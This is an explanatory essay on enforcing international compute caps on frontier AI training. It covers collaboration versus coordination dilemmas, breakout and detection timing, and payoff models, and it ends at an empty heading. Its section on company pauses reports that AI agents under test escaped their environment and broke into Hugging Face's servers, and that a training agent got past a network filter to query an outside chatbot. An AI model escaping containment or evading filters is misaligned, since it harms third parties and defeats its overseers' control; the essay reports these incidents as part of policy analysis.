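# Enforcing limits on frontier AI training: why states would exceed a compute cap and what an agreement would need to stop them

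## What are training limits, and what is a collaboration problem?

A training limit is a rule that restricts how companies and governments may build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially the most capable ones, known as frontier AI. Several research groups have drafted international agreements to set such limits because they worry that systems far more capable than people could escape human control, or that states and criminals could use them to cause a catastrophe. Any such agreement faces what international relations theorists call a collaboration problem. A state may want every state, itself included, to respect the limit, and still do better by quietly exceeding it while the others comply. Theorists had explained what an agreement needs to survive this problem long before the AI debate began.

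### Training runs and training compute

An AI model is, roughly, a long list of numbers that a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to produce an output, such as an answer. A training run sets those numbers. Computers work through an enormous body of text or other data, repeatedly comparing the model's output with the output the developers want and adjusting the numbers slightly to shrink the difference. One addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOP in a run is the model's training compute.

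A similar abbreviation, FLOP/s, means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or cluster. A limit can use either measure, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out in its survey of enforcement proposals. Multiplying speed by time gives the total. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, close to the peak speed of a leading 2023 chip on 16-bit numbers, would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips would need about 12 days at peak speed, and longer in practice, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP each, according to an estimate cited in the *Summary* of a draft treaty published that year by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work towards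 superhuman AI.

AI chips are also called AI accelerators or GPUs. According to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the near future of AI, they are far more effective for training than the ordinary processor in a laptop because most of the arithmetic in training can run in parallel. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit called the H100-equivalent, which is the computing speed of one NVIDIA H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research organization that tracks AI computing, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 chip has a rate about 2.3 times that of an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI cautions that this is an imperfect proxy, because real performance can diverge from a chip's specifications.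 This matters somewhat for a treaty, since two clusters with the same official size might not train a model equally fast.

### Why compute became the thing to limit

Training a frontier model also takes data, algorithms and skilled people, but proposals concentrate on compute because it is easier for outsiders to track and control. Data sets and algorithms are hard to govern because one person can copy them and send them anywhere at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four ways in which compute differs: its users need physical hardware that others can detect, a supplier can deny someone access to it, anyone with access can count it, and very few companies make up its supply chain. The paper also compares compute to uranium, which inspectors have been counting for decades.

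A state that wanted to train a frontier model in secret would also have to acquire, house, power and cool an amount of equipment that is hard to hide in its accounts. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes frontier clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators. Epoch AI puts the price of these chips at tens of thousands of dollars each and says demand exceeds supply. For comparison, MIRI prices a cluster of sixteen H100-equivalents, about what a well-funded university laboratory has, at roughly $500,000 in 2025.

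The uranium analogy is imperfect, though, because physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs, while better algorithms keep lowering the amount of compute a given AI capability requires. Koopmanschap and Barten build their analysis around this problem, asking at what size of hidden facility each enforcement measure stops working. MIRI's draft therefore restricts some research into algorithms and chips as well as the training runs. Compute is a stand-in for what the drafters care about, and its accuracy depends on how often someone revises the limits.

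### Caps, pauses and ceilings

A *compute cap* bans training runs that use more than a stated number of FLOP. For example, the MIRI draft agreement would bar parties from conducting or permitting any run above 10^24 FLOP. Its full text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

A *development pause* is an agreed halt to training more capable frontier models, either for a period or until the parties have met certain conditions. The best-known current example is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The news site Semafor reported in 2026 that the group wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the two governments in the scenario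 reach an agreement in 2029, halt development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centers.

A *capability ceiling* bans systems that can do certain things, however much compute went into them. Article I of the MIRI draft sets such a ceiling by forbidding the parties to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people.

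One agreement can include more than one kind of limit. In the MIRI draft, the ceiling states the purpose, the cap gives inspectors something they can check, and a technical body tests new models so that it can move the cap as the field changes. This makes sense because inspectors can estimate the FLOP in a run while it is under way, whereas even a model's developers may learn that it has a forbidden ability only by testing the finished model, after the violation has already happened. A pause falls between a cap and a ceiling in how easily it can be checked, since the parties would still have to agree on what makes one model "more capable" than another.

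### Stein's two dilemmas

No world government can hold the United States and China to any of this. Oye (1985) argued in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states cannot guarantee they will keep their promises, because they cannot hand ultimate control over their conduct to a higher authority. Yet states do make agreements, and keep many of them. The political scientist Arthur Stein (1982) tried to explain when and how in *Coordination and Collaboration*. He treated states as self-interested and independent, and argued that they sometimes gain by giving up independent decisions for joint ones. He called these arrangements regimes.

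Governments often have no reason to make an agreement. If one wants to send disaster relief and another wants to receive it, each gets what it most prefers by acting on its own. Stein identified two situations in which acting alone leads to bad results.

In a *dilemma of common aversions*, the parties want to avoid the same outcome, and no option is best regardless of what the others choose. Stein called this a problem of *coordination*. An example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Drivers care little whether everyone keeps left or right, but they care a great deal that everyone does the same. Any convention that lets drivers predict one another solves the problem, and nobody then needs to watch for cheating, because a driver who switches sides gains nothing and probably crashes.

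Coordination can still involve hard bargaining, because the parties may disagree about which convention to adopt, just as two drivers who reach a crossroads together would each prefer to go first. But a party that dislikes the settled convention gains nothing by violating it secretly. It will break the convention openly, accepting some loss, to push the others towards a different one.

In a *dilemma of common interests*, each party does what is best for itself, and together they reach a result that all of them like less than another they could have had. The better result is unstable, because once the parties reach it, each can gain immediately by departing from it. Stein's standard case is arms limits, in particular the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union on strategic nuclear weapons. On the usual view, each side preferred mutual limits to an unlimited arms race,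 but would have liked even better to build in secret while the other kept its word. Stein called the solution *collaboration*. The parties have to define cooperation and cheating explicitly, and each needs confidence that it could spot the other's cheating immediately.

When Stein calls coordination "self-enforcing", he means that departing from the agreement immediately harms the party that departs, as in a head-on collision. Some economists use the term more broadly, for any agreement in which fear of later retaliation is enough to make the parties comply. A compute cap that states respected only because they feared each other's response could count as self-enforcing in the economists' sense, but it would still be a collaboration problem in Stein's, since someone would have to notice a breach and respond.

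MIRI calls the race to superintelligence a "coordination problem", which is fine in ordinary speech. In Stein's terms it is mostly a collaboration problem because, as MIRI goes on to say, building a machine that goes rogue serves nobody, but AI brings real benefits and no state wants to fall behind its rivals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of rules built into AI chips, discusses a standard criticism of AI agreements, that the temptation to defect and gain an advantage in the race would be too great. The strength of that temptation depends on the payoffs, and a state that was certain that crossing the line would destroy it too would not be tempted.

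When Stein (1990) reprinted the argument in *Why Nations Cooperate*, he added a note that a later chapter challenges the standard view of arms races, because some rivals try to do better than each other rather than simply to do well. A government that cared only about its lead over the other side would not prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing if its lead were the same in both. An agreement would then have no common interest to protect, and monitoring could not create one. The theory of collaboration applies to AI only if governments care about something besides the lead, such as avoiding a catastrophe or saving the cost of the race.

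### What the theory predicts

Where that condition holds, the prediction is fairly definite. A collaboration agreement needs detailed rules, monitoring, and, in practice, sanctions or another cost for cheaters, while a coordination agreement can rest on a convention. Stein's nonmilitary example is the International Coffee Agreement, under which exporting countries shared out the market. It had extensive enforcement provisions and an elaborate system for monitoring its members. Koopmanschap and Barten, working from practical considerations, list similar requirements for AI: rules, an institution that enforces them and penalizes violations, and the technical means of verification.

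Collaboration may also involve a formal organization, though this is less certain. Stein thought collaboration was more likely than coordination to produce one because it requires enforcement, but he treated organizations as neither necessary nor sufficient. Coordination sometimes involves one too. For example, the International Civil Aviation Organization makes sure that pilots and air traffic controllers always have English in common, which is purely a coordination task.

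The claim is that the components are necessary, and nobody in this literature claims that they are sufficient. A training limit that lasted for years with vague rules and no inspections, between states that could have cheated, would therefore be evidence against the theory. The collapse of a limit that had all the components would be much weaker evidence against it.

### Three clocks

Monitoring and sanctions help only if they work in time. Arms control has well-developed ideas about this timing, many of them from the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. Breakout time usually means how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, according to *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute paper by a former senior official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to make Iran's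 breakout time at least 12 months for more than a decade, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*.

For AI, *breakout time* is the time from a state's decision to break the limit until it has the system that the limit was meant to prevent. *Detection lag* runs from the start of the violation until other states have evidence they are willing to act on, which may be a good deal later than their first suspicion. *Response time* runs from that evidence until an action that stops or offsets the violation takes effect. The basic condition for an enforceable limit is then

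detection lag + response time < breakout time.

If the other parties take longer to detect a violation and respond than the violator needs to get what it wants, their response comes too late. Gan states the same condition for a pause between two countries. The leading country must be able to detect a violation and restart its own program before its rival could catch up, or the pause must be due to end before then.

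Breakout time can start before detection time does. A state might decide to cheat, spend a year on preparations that the agreement allows, and only then commit its first violation. That year counts towards breakout time but gives the other parties no extra warning, so it has to be subtracted from the breakout time on the right-hand side. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a paper on the agency's inspection goals, explains that nuclear inspectors assume the state already has the secret facilities, has tested the processes and has built the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Detection time should then roughly match the time it takes to turn diverted material into weapon components. Rules for AI could also make preparations such as building an undeclared data center a violation, so that the detection clock starts sooner.

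The time construction would add is uncertain. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives about 4 months for the fastest build of a frontier data center so far, and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build. A state that already has the chips and the building could break the limits without this delay.

Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies. In Gan's example, a rival that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the rival would need only 8.6 months after a year of perfect compliance, and 5.7 after two years. Discovering cheating ten months after it begins would therefore be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year in. Gan takes the inputs from a scenario and presents them as illustrative, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but any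 steady growth in compute would shorten breakout time.

Response time depends partly on how the agreement restrains the states that obey it. The 2025 study of hardware guarantees compares agreements in which chips only help verify what their owners do with agreements in which chips block forbidden uses. Under a blocking agreement, a state that had secretly worked out how to defeat the blocks could start racing immediately, while its rival, after discovering the breach, would still have to unlock its own chips before responding.

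## Why would a state exceed a limit that it wants everyone to keep?

Suppose two states have agreed to a limit on AI training, and each can comply or secretly exceed it. The table gives an illustrative value that each government puts on each outcome, with the row state's value first.

| | Rival complies | Rival exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State exceeds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

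If the rival complies, the state gets 3 by complying and 5 by exceeding the limit. If the rival exceeds it, the state gets 0 by complying and 1 by exceeding. The state therefore does better by exceeding the limit whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both exceed the limit and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which each of two prisoners can shorten his own sentence by informing on the other, though both serve less time if both keep quiet than if both inform. The payoffs are usually labeled T, the temptation to exceed the cap while the other state complies (5); R, the reward when both comply (3); P, the punishment when both exceed it (1); and S, the sucker's payoff for complying alone (0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S give the same result.

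Some governments may not rank the outcomes this way. If a government prefers a race to joint restraint, Oye calls the game Deadlock, and no agreement can help. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) start out this way, since in each round two players who both play unsafe earn 2 each and two who both play safe earn 1 each. Joint restraint becomes the better choice only because the risk of disaster builds up over the race. Two safe players expect 59 each in total, while two unsafe players expect 68 times their chance of avoiding disaster, so playing safe is better for both once the risk exceeds about 13%. Governments' common interest in a training limit likewise depends on how dangerous they think a race would be.

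### Repeating the game

States deal with each other year after year, so they have something to lose in the future by cheating now. How much that loss matters to a government depends on δ, the weight it gives the next period relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9 per quarter, a benefit three months away counts for 90% of the same benefit today, and a benefit a year away counts for about 66%.

Suppose each state complies until it discovers cheating and then races for good. A state that cheats unnoticed gets T for k periods, and P in every period after that. A state that complies gets R throughout. Adding up the two streams, with later periods weighted by δ, shows that complying is at least as good when

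δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a state gains each quarter by cheating, here 2, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls when the race begins, here 4, so the ratio is 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 about 0.48, a state does better by complying if its cheating would go undetected for six quarters, but not if it would go undetected for seven. Complying forever has a total value of 30, compared with 28.7 for cheating for six quarters and 30.9 for seven.

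k has to cover both detection lag and response time, because the cheater keeps collecting 5 until the other side's response takes effect. The figure of a year and a half is sensitive to the inputs. A government with δ = 0.8 would cheat if it expected to go unpunished for more than 3 quarters, and one with δ = 0.95 only if it expected more than 13. If T were 9 instead of 5, a government with δ = 0.9 would keep to the cap only if it expected a response to take effect within 2 quarters. Nobody can measure these values for a real government, so the formula is more useful for showing what discourages cheating (faster detection, a smaller gain from cheating, a worse outcome if both sides race) than for setting a deadline.

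Oye adds that repetition helps only if the states expect to keep dealing with each other, they care enough about later rounds, and one round does not change the payoffs of the next by much. A leader in a final term probably cares less about later rounds than one who expects re-election. But a long future also gives governments more reason to bargain hard over the terms, as the political scientist James Fearon argued.

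In theory, a pause with a fixed end date could unravel backwards from its last period. Neither state can threaten later retaliation in that period, so both exceed the limit. Knowing that, neither has a reason to comply in the period before, and so on back to the start. Oye thinks this matters little in international relations because governments rarely know which period is the last. They would know in a scheduled pause, but a state that cheats one month before the end gains only about a month's head start. The temptation to cheat therefore shrinks as the end date approaches, and the unravelling may never begin.

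### Fines

The parties could also punish a violation without abandoning the limit, for example with sanctions. To deter a single period of cheating, the penalty multiplied by the chance of catching the violator must be at least T − R, which is 2 here. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a penalty of 4 is enough. If they catch one in ten, the penalty must be 20, four times the largest payoff in the table. The violator gains another 2 in each period it cheats, so a penalty fixed in advance is less effective against a long violation.

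Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that commitments between states can change the payoffs enough when survival is at stake. This is a serious problem for fines, but less of one for detection early enough to take away the gain itself. Early discovery that cuts a violator's payoff from 5 to 1 acts as a penalty of 4, so a 50% chance of it would deter the violation.

Gan repeats this calculation with other illustrative payoffs: 3.2 for an unanswered breakout, 2.5 for joint restraint and 1.0 for a contested race. A 32% chance of timely discovery is then enough to deter a state that calculates as the model assumes. But a state that went ahead anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and by Gan's formula the parties would need about six times as much monitoring to cut its chance of success to 10%.

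### When cheating wins for good

All of this assumes that punishment comes early enough to hurt the cheater. Suppose instead that a cheater who goes unnoticed for k quarters has some chance of securing a permanent lead, worth 5 in every later period whatever the others do. If that chance is zero, the earlier answer of six quarters stands. Cheating becomes the better choice at a chance of just 6% if it goes unnoticed for six quarters, about 24% for four quarters, and about 44% for one. If success is certain, cheating is worth 50 and complying is worth 30, so the threat of a later race cannot deter cheating.

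Oye compares such cases to a surprise attack, which changes the options available afterwards and so resembles a game played once. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models this possibility. In each round, two countries choose a cautious or an accelerated program, and the game ends if one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most economically and militarily relevant tasks. When AGI is unlikely in any given round, the threat of retaliation can sustain caution, provided that joint caution brings better returns along the way than joint acceleration. When AGI is likely to arrive soon, those returns matter little and the one-time gain from accelerating can outweigh them. The threat of retaliation is therefore weakest when a state is close to building the system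 the limit is meant to prevent, so the other parties have to stop the violation before it succeeds.

A lead might not last. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower advances from the start of a 36-month pause and overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6. Overtaking would be decisive only if the follower could do something irreversible with its temporary lead.

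### The assurance objection

So far the state that exceeds the limit has been able to enjoy the result. If the limit exists because the technology might cause a catastrophe, this is a strange assumption. Suppose that exceeding it carries a 10% chance of a disaster that costs every state 20, in place of whatever it would otherwise have received. Exceeding against a compliant rival is then worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint. If the risk is the same whether one state exceeds or both do, the table becomes:

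| | Rival complies | Rival exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | 3, 3 | −2, 2.5 |
| **State exceeds** | 2.5, −2 | −1.1, −1.1 |

A state that trusts its rival to comply does best by complying too. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game or stag hunt. Under Stein's definitions it is a coordination problem, and an agreement would need sanctions much less.

Katzke and Futerman make this argument about superintelligence, calling the situation a "trust dilemma". They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as people who favor racing believe. But they argue that the system would be just as powerful if its owner lost control of it, that rivals might go to war to stop it, and that a government that did control it could end democracy at home. They conclude that states would race only if they expected others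 to, that verification could be "far from perfect", and that an agreement would probably need little enforcement.

In other models, too, the danger can change the game. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country's gain from accelerating against a cautious rival is the increase in its odds of being first, multiplied by the difference in value between being first and second. If that difference is worth 80 and the odds rise from 50% to 75%, the gain is 20. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss from acceleration is below 20 and a coordination game if it is above. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cumulative catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, puts the crossover, the point where the game changes, at a 10% chance of doom if doom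 is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. In the table above, the crossover is 8%.

The objection is right that a state may have no temptation to exceed a limit its rival keeps, but mutual racing remains an equilibrium. A state that expects its rival to exceed the limit gets −1.1 by exceeding it too and −2 by complying, because holding back alone does not remove the shared risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when the winner takes nearly everything, a higher shared risk deters no one and widens the range of conditions under which states race despite expecting to end up worse off.

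Katzke and Futerman illustrate this logic with an example. The United States thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control of its own. It therefore builds one. An inspection regime that lowered the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision.

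In the second table, complying is the better choice for a state that is at least 64% sure its rival will comply. Katzke and Futerman's own payoffs require only 11%, if one reads the column player's number first, which is the order that makes their argument work. The figure is low because they give 0 to a state that complies alone and 1 to a state that joins the race, so a state loses little by trusting a rival that then races. If complying alone were worth −10 in the first table instead of 0, a state would need to be about 95% sure after adding the 10% risk. The two sides of this debate disagree mainly about whether racing protects a state from a rival that races. If it does, states need good monitoring even in an assurance game.

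A state's choice also depends on how much a second racer adds to the risk. In the example, if mutual racing raises the chance of disaster from 10% to more than about 14%, a state does better to comply even when its rival does not. Its threat to retaliate by racing is then not credible, so a rival government that worried less about disaster could exceed the limit and expect no race in reply.

Governments disagree about risk, and so do experts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which the median forecast for human extinction is around 5%, while 38% to 51% of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance to disasters of that order. Those estimates fall on both sides of the 8% crossover. A government that puts the risk at 5% values exceeding the limit against a compliant rival at 3.75, so it would exceed. A rival that puts the risk at 10%, but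 knows the first government would exceed, would expect a race and join it. One skeptical government is therefore enough to bring back the collaboration problem for both. The problem would be milder, however, because the skeptic's own fear of catastrophe lowers the expected penalty needed to deter it from 2 in the original table to 0.75.

### Leaders and followers

Real rivals do not have identical payoffs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams of unequal ability competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, and its score is its ability minus its precaution. The highest score wins, and the winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its precaution. When everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader's precaution equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them, up to a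 maximum of 1. Enmity of 1 means that a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. At that enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a precaution of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles its precaution to 0.6.

In that model, knowing more about rivals can also be dangerous. With two teams, full enmity, and abilities that vary over the same range as precautions, the chance of disaster is one half when nobody knows anyone's ability and two thirds when everybody does. The teams have no agreement, so they can use the information only to race, whereas inspectors' reports would also help states to comply. Still, the result is some reason for inspectors to report compliance without revealing how advanced each side is.

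A state that is behind usually has more to gain by cheating than the leader does. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it races and none if it pauses, and that a pausing state can still reach superintelligence first. In a winner-takes-all contest, a leader with an 88% chance of winning if both states behave alike would raise its chance to 97% by racing while the follower pauses. The follower would raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. Under the paper's formulas, the leader pauses, even against a racing follower, once it considers catastrophe about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good. The follower keeps racing until it considers catastrophe about 3.6 times as bad. This result depends on the leader keeping its advantage while it pauses.

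A leader may want an agreement mostly as a way to pause for longer. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29% if the leader pauses alone, and to 27% if the follower pauses too. But the leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken. These reductions assume that the first state to finish can remove the danger for everyone. If the follower instead completes its own program afterwards, even a 24-month joint pause leaves the chance of catastrophe at 79%.

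Concern about relative position makes a limit harder to sustain. Suppose a government subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. With δ = 0.9 and the payoffs in the first table, the limit can then tolerate two quarters of undetected cheating instead of six. If the government subtracts all of its rival's payoff, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both worth zero, and the limit can tolerate no delay in detection. Stein saw no common interest to protect in this extreme case.

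Which state a limit disadvantages depends on the kind of limit. A *pause* freezes the gap, so the leader keeps its lead and the follower has the stronger reason to cheat. But a follower that cheats would progress more slowly than its distance behind suggests. In Gan's calibration, 81% of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this contribution shrinks as the gap closes. A leader that cheats has no one to learn from, but it starts at the frontier and every month of secret work adds to its lead.

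A low compute cap instead gives the leader the stronger motive to exceed it. Under the 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft, the leader's largest clusters would lose their value for training, while a follower would need only enough chips to reach the cap. The leader would keep its better algorithms and perhaps its existing models, but it would lose much of its lead in new ones, and it would already own the chips needed to exceed the cap. A cap set just above the leader's largest past run would be more like a pause for the leader and would leave the follower room to grow.

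Under a *capability ceiling*, states can compete freely until one gets close to the forbidden capability. The leader gets there first and has to wait while the follower closes the gap, so the leader's incentive to exceed the ceiling grows over time. Equal compute does not make this safer. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

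The assurance argument is strongest for a ceiling on superintelligence, because the ceiling forbids the dangerous act itself. It is much weaker for a compute cap. A run slightly above 10^24 FLOP carries far less than a 10% risk of catastrophe, since developers have already trained dozens of larger models. Katzke and Futerman's optimism is similarly limited, since they expect controls on AI in general to fail. Two governments that are both too frightened to build a superintelligence might still each see an advantage in exceeding the cap tenfold.

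## How have companies and governments behaved when asked to slow down?

A company or government that wants a joint limit but fears that others will cheat can be expected to refuse to stop alone and to offer to stop if everyone else does and someone can verify it. One that prefers the race will also refuse to stop alone, so refusing is only weak evidence of wanting a joint limit. Responses to a proposed joint limit are much better evidence, and in 2026 several AI companies, the United States and China all had to respond to calls for a slowdown.

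### Company pledges and pauses

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that requires extra safeguards as models reach certain levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly.

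In June Anthropic made another pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The post is probably right that at least one rival won't slow down. But a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown and feared falling behind would make the same offer, so the pledge is little evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere.

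OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In July, agents it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a repository for AI software. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned run until August 28. Six days later, it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

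A company whose agents have just attacked someone else's servers has reasons to stop even if it has no rivals, so these pauses are poor evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a joint limit. OpenAI also set its own standard for when it was safe to resume, so other companies could not have treated the pause as a commitment.

### What Anthropic did alone

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that it was needed because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because more capable agents that behaved like the ones in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not ask anyone to halt training.

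Anthropic took one of his three steps on its own, by admitting embedded evaluators. These are outsiders, for example from the nonprofit METR, who have roughly an employee's access and check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to. The other two steps contain the limits on the pace of progress, and both depend on other people. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, some of which would need government support for legal reasons. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allowed.

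Anthropic thus accepted monitoring unilaterally and made most of the slowdown conditional. This fits the collaboration reading, since hosting evaluators takes staff time and exposes some secrets but hardly weakens a company's competitive position. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay but added that research itself was unlikely to slow. Even the loss of secrecy seems to have mattered. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have given evaluators less than employee-like access because they have intellectual property to protect.

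At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had also slowed down somewhat without waiting for others. It had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the large training run that comes before refinement, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It had paused the general release of new frontier models, and it would wait 14 days before using any new one to make future models more capable. Smaller-scale research and development continues, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

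A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not delay at all, but Anthropic's six-week delay is a modest departure from the theory. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial". He said American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead. A company might well accept a delay of that length for its own benefit, and Reuters reported that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

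According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Holding back a release costs revenue but does not in itself slow the training of the next model.

The clearest sign of a collaboration problem is that Anthropic wants the law to make everyone wait longer than it makes itself wait. Amodei asks Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend, while Anthropic's own is 14 days. A company indifferent to what its rivals did would have less reason for such a gap. The gap may have other explanations, since Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment that could lengthen, and people who ask for laws often ask for more than they expect to get.

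Outsiders can verify very little of this, so a rival deciding whether to slow down too cannot rely on it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. Its author still believes something was delayed, because Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month and a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic nevertheless released two new models on November 9, and Google released four between mid-October and November 18.

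A single law can bind all the companies in one country, but no legislature can bind both the United States and China. Amodei's legislative principles would let authorities block the training of models that fail to meet safety standards, and he would also write the waiting period into law.

Amodei wants to slow the AI race but apparently not to stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. A verified worldwide pause would address the first reason, but the other two would still count against it. thezvi asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and presumes that he would not. If that is right, the collaboration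 problem describes Amodei's position on speed limits but not his position on a pause.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The U.S. and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI. After Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington in late September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet next by November, and a communication channel for incidents (summarized in Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the talks concern the superhuman systems that the draft treaties would ban. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

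According to a 2026 article in the online journal War on the Rocks, the measures include no enforcement or verification and would not restrain AI development in either country. The article classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary arrangements that help rivals avoid misreading each other. The usual example is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow.

In Stein's terms, the channel mostly addresses a coordination problem. Neither government wants to mistake a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, so a warning that prevents the mistake helps both. But a government could still benefit from concealing an embarrassing incident, so the lack of notification rules matters. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told the US broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would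 then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, describes a broader agreement, but its central phrase is too vague to count as a limit. Even on Bessent's account, the commitment covers military use of AI and does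 not limit training. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected.

### The leaders who asked for verification

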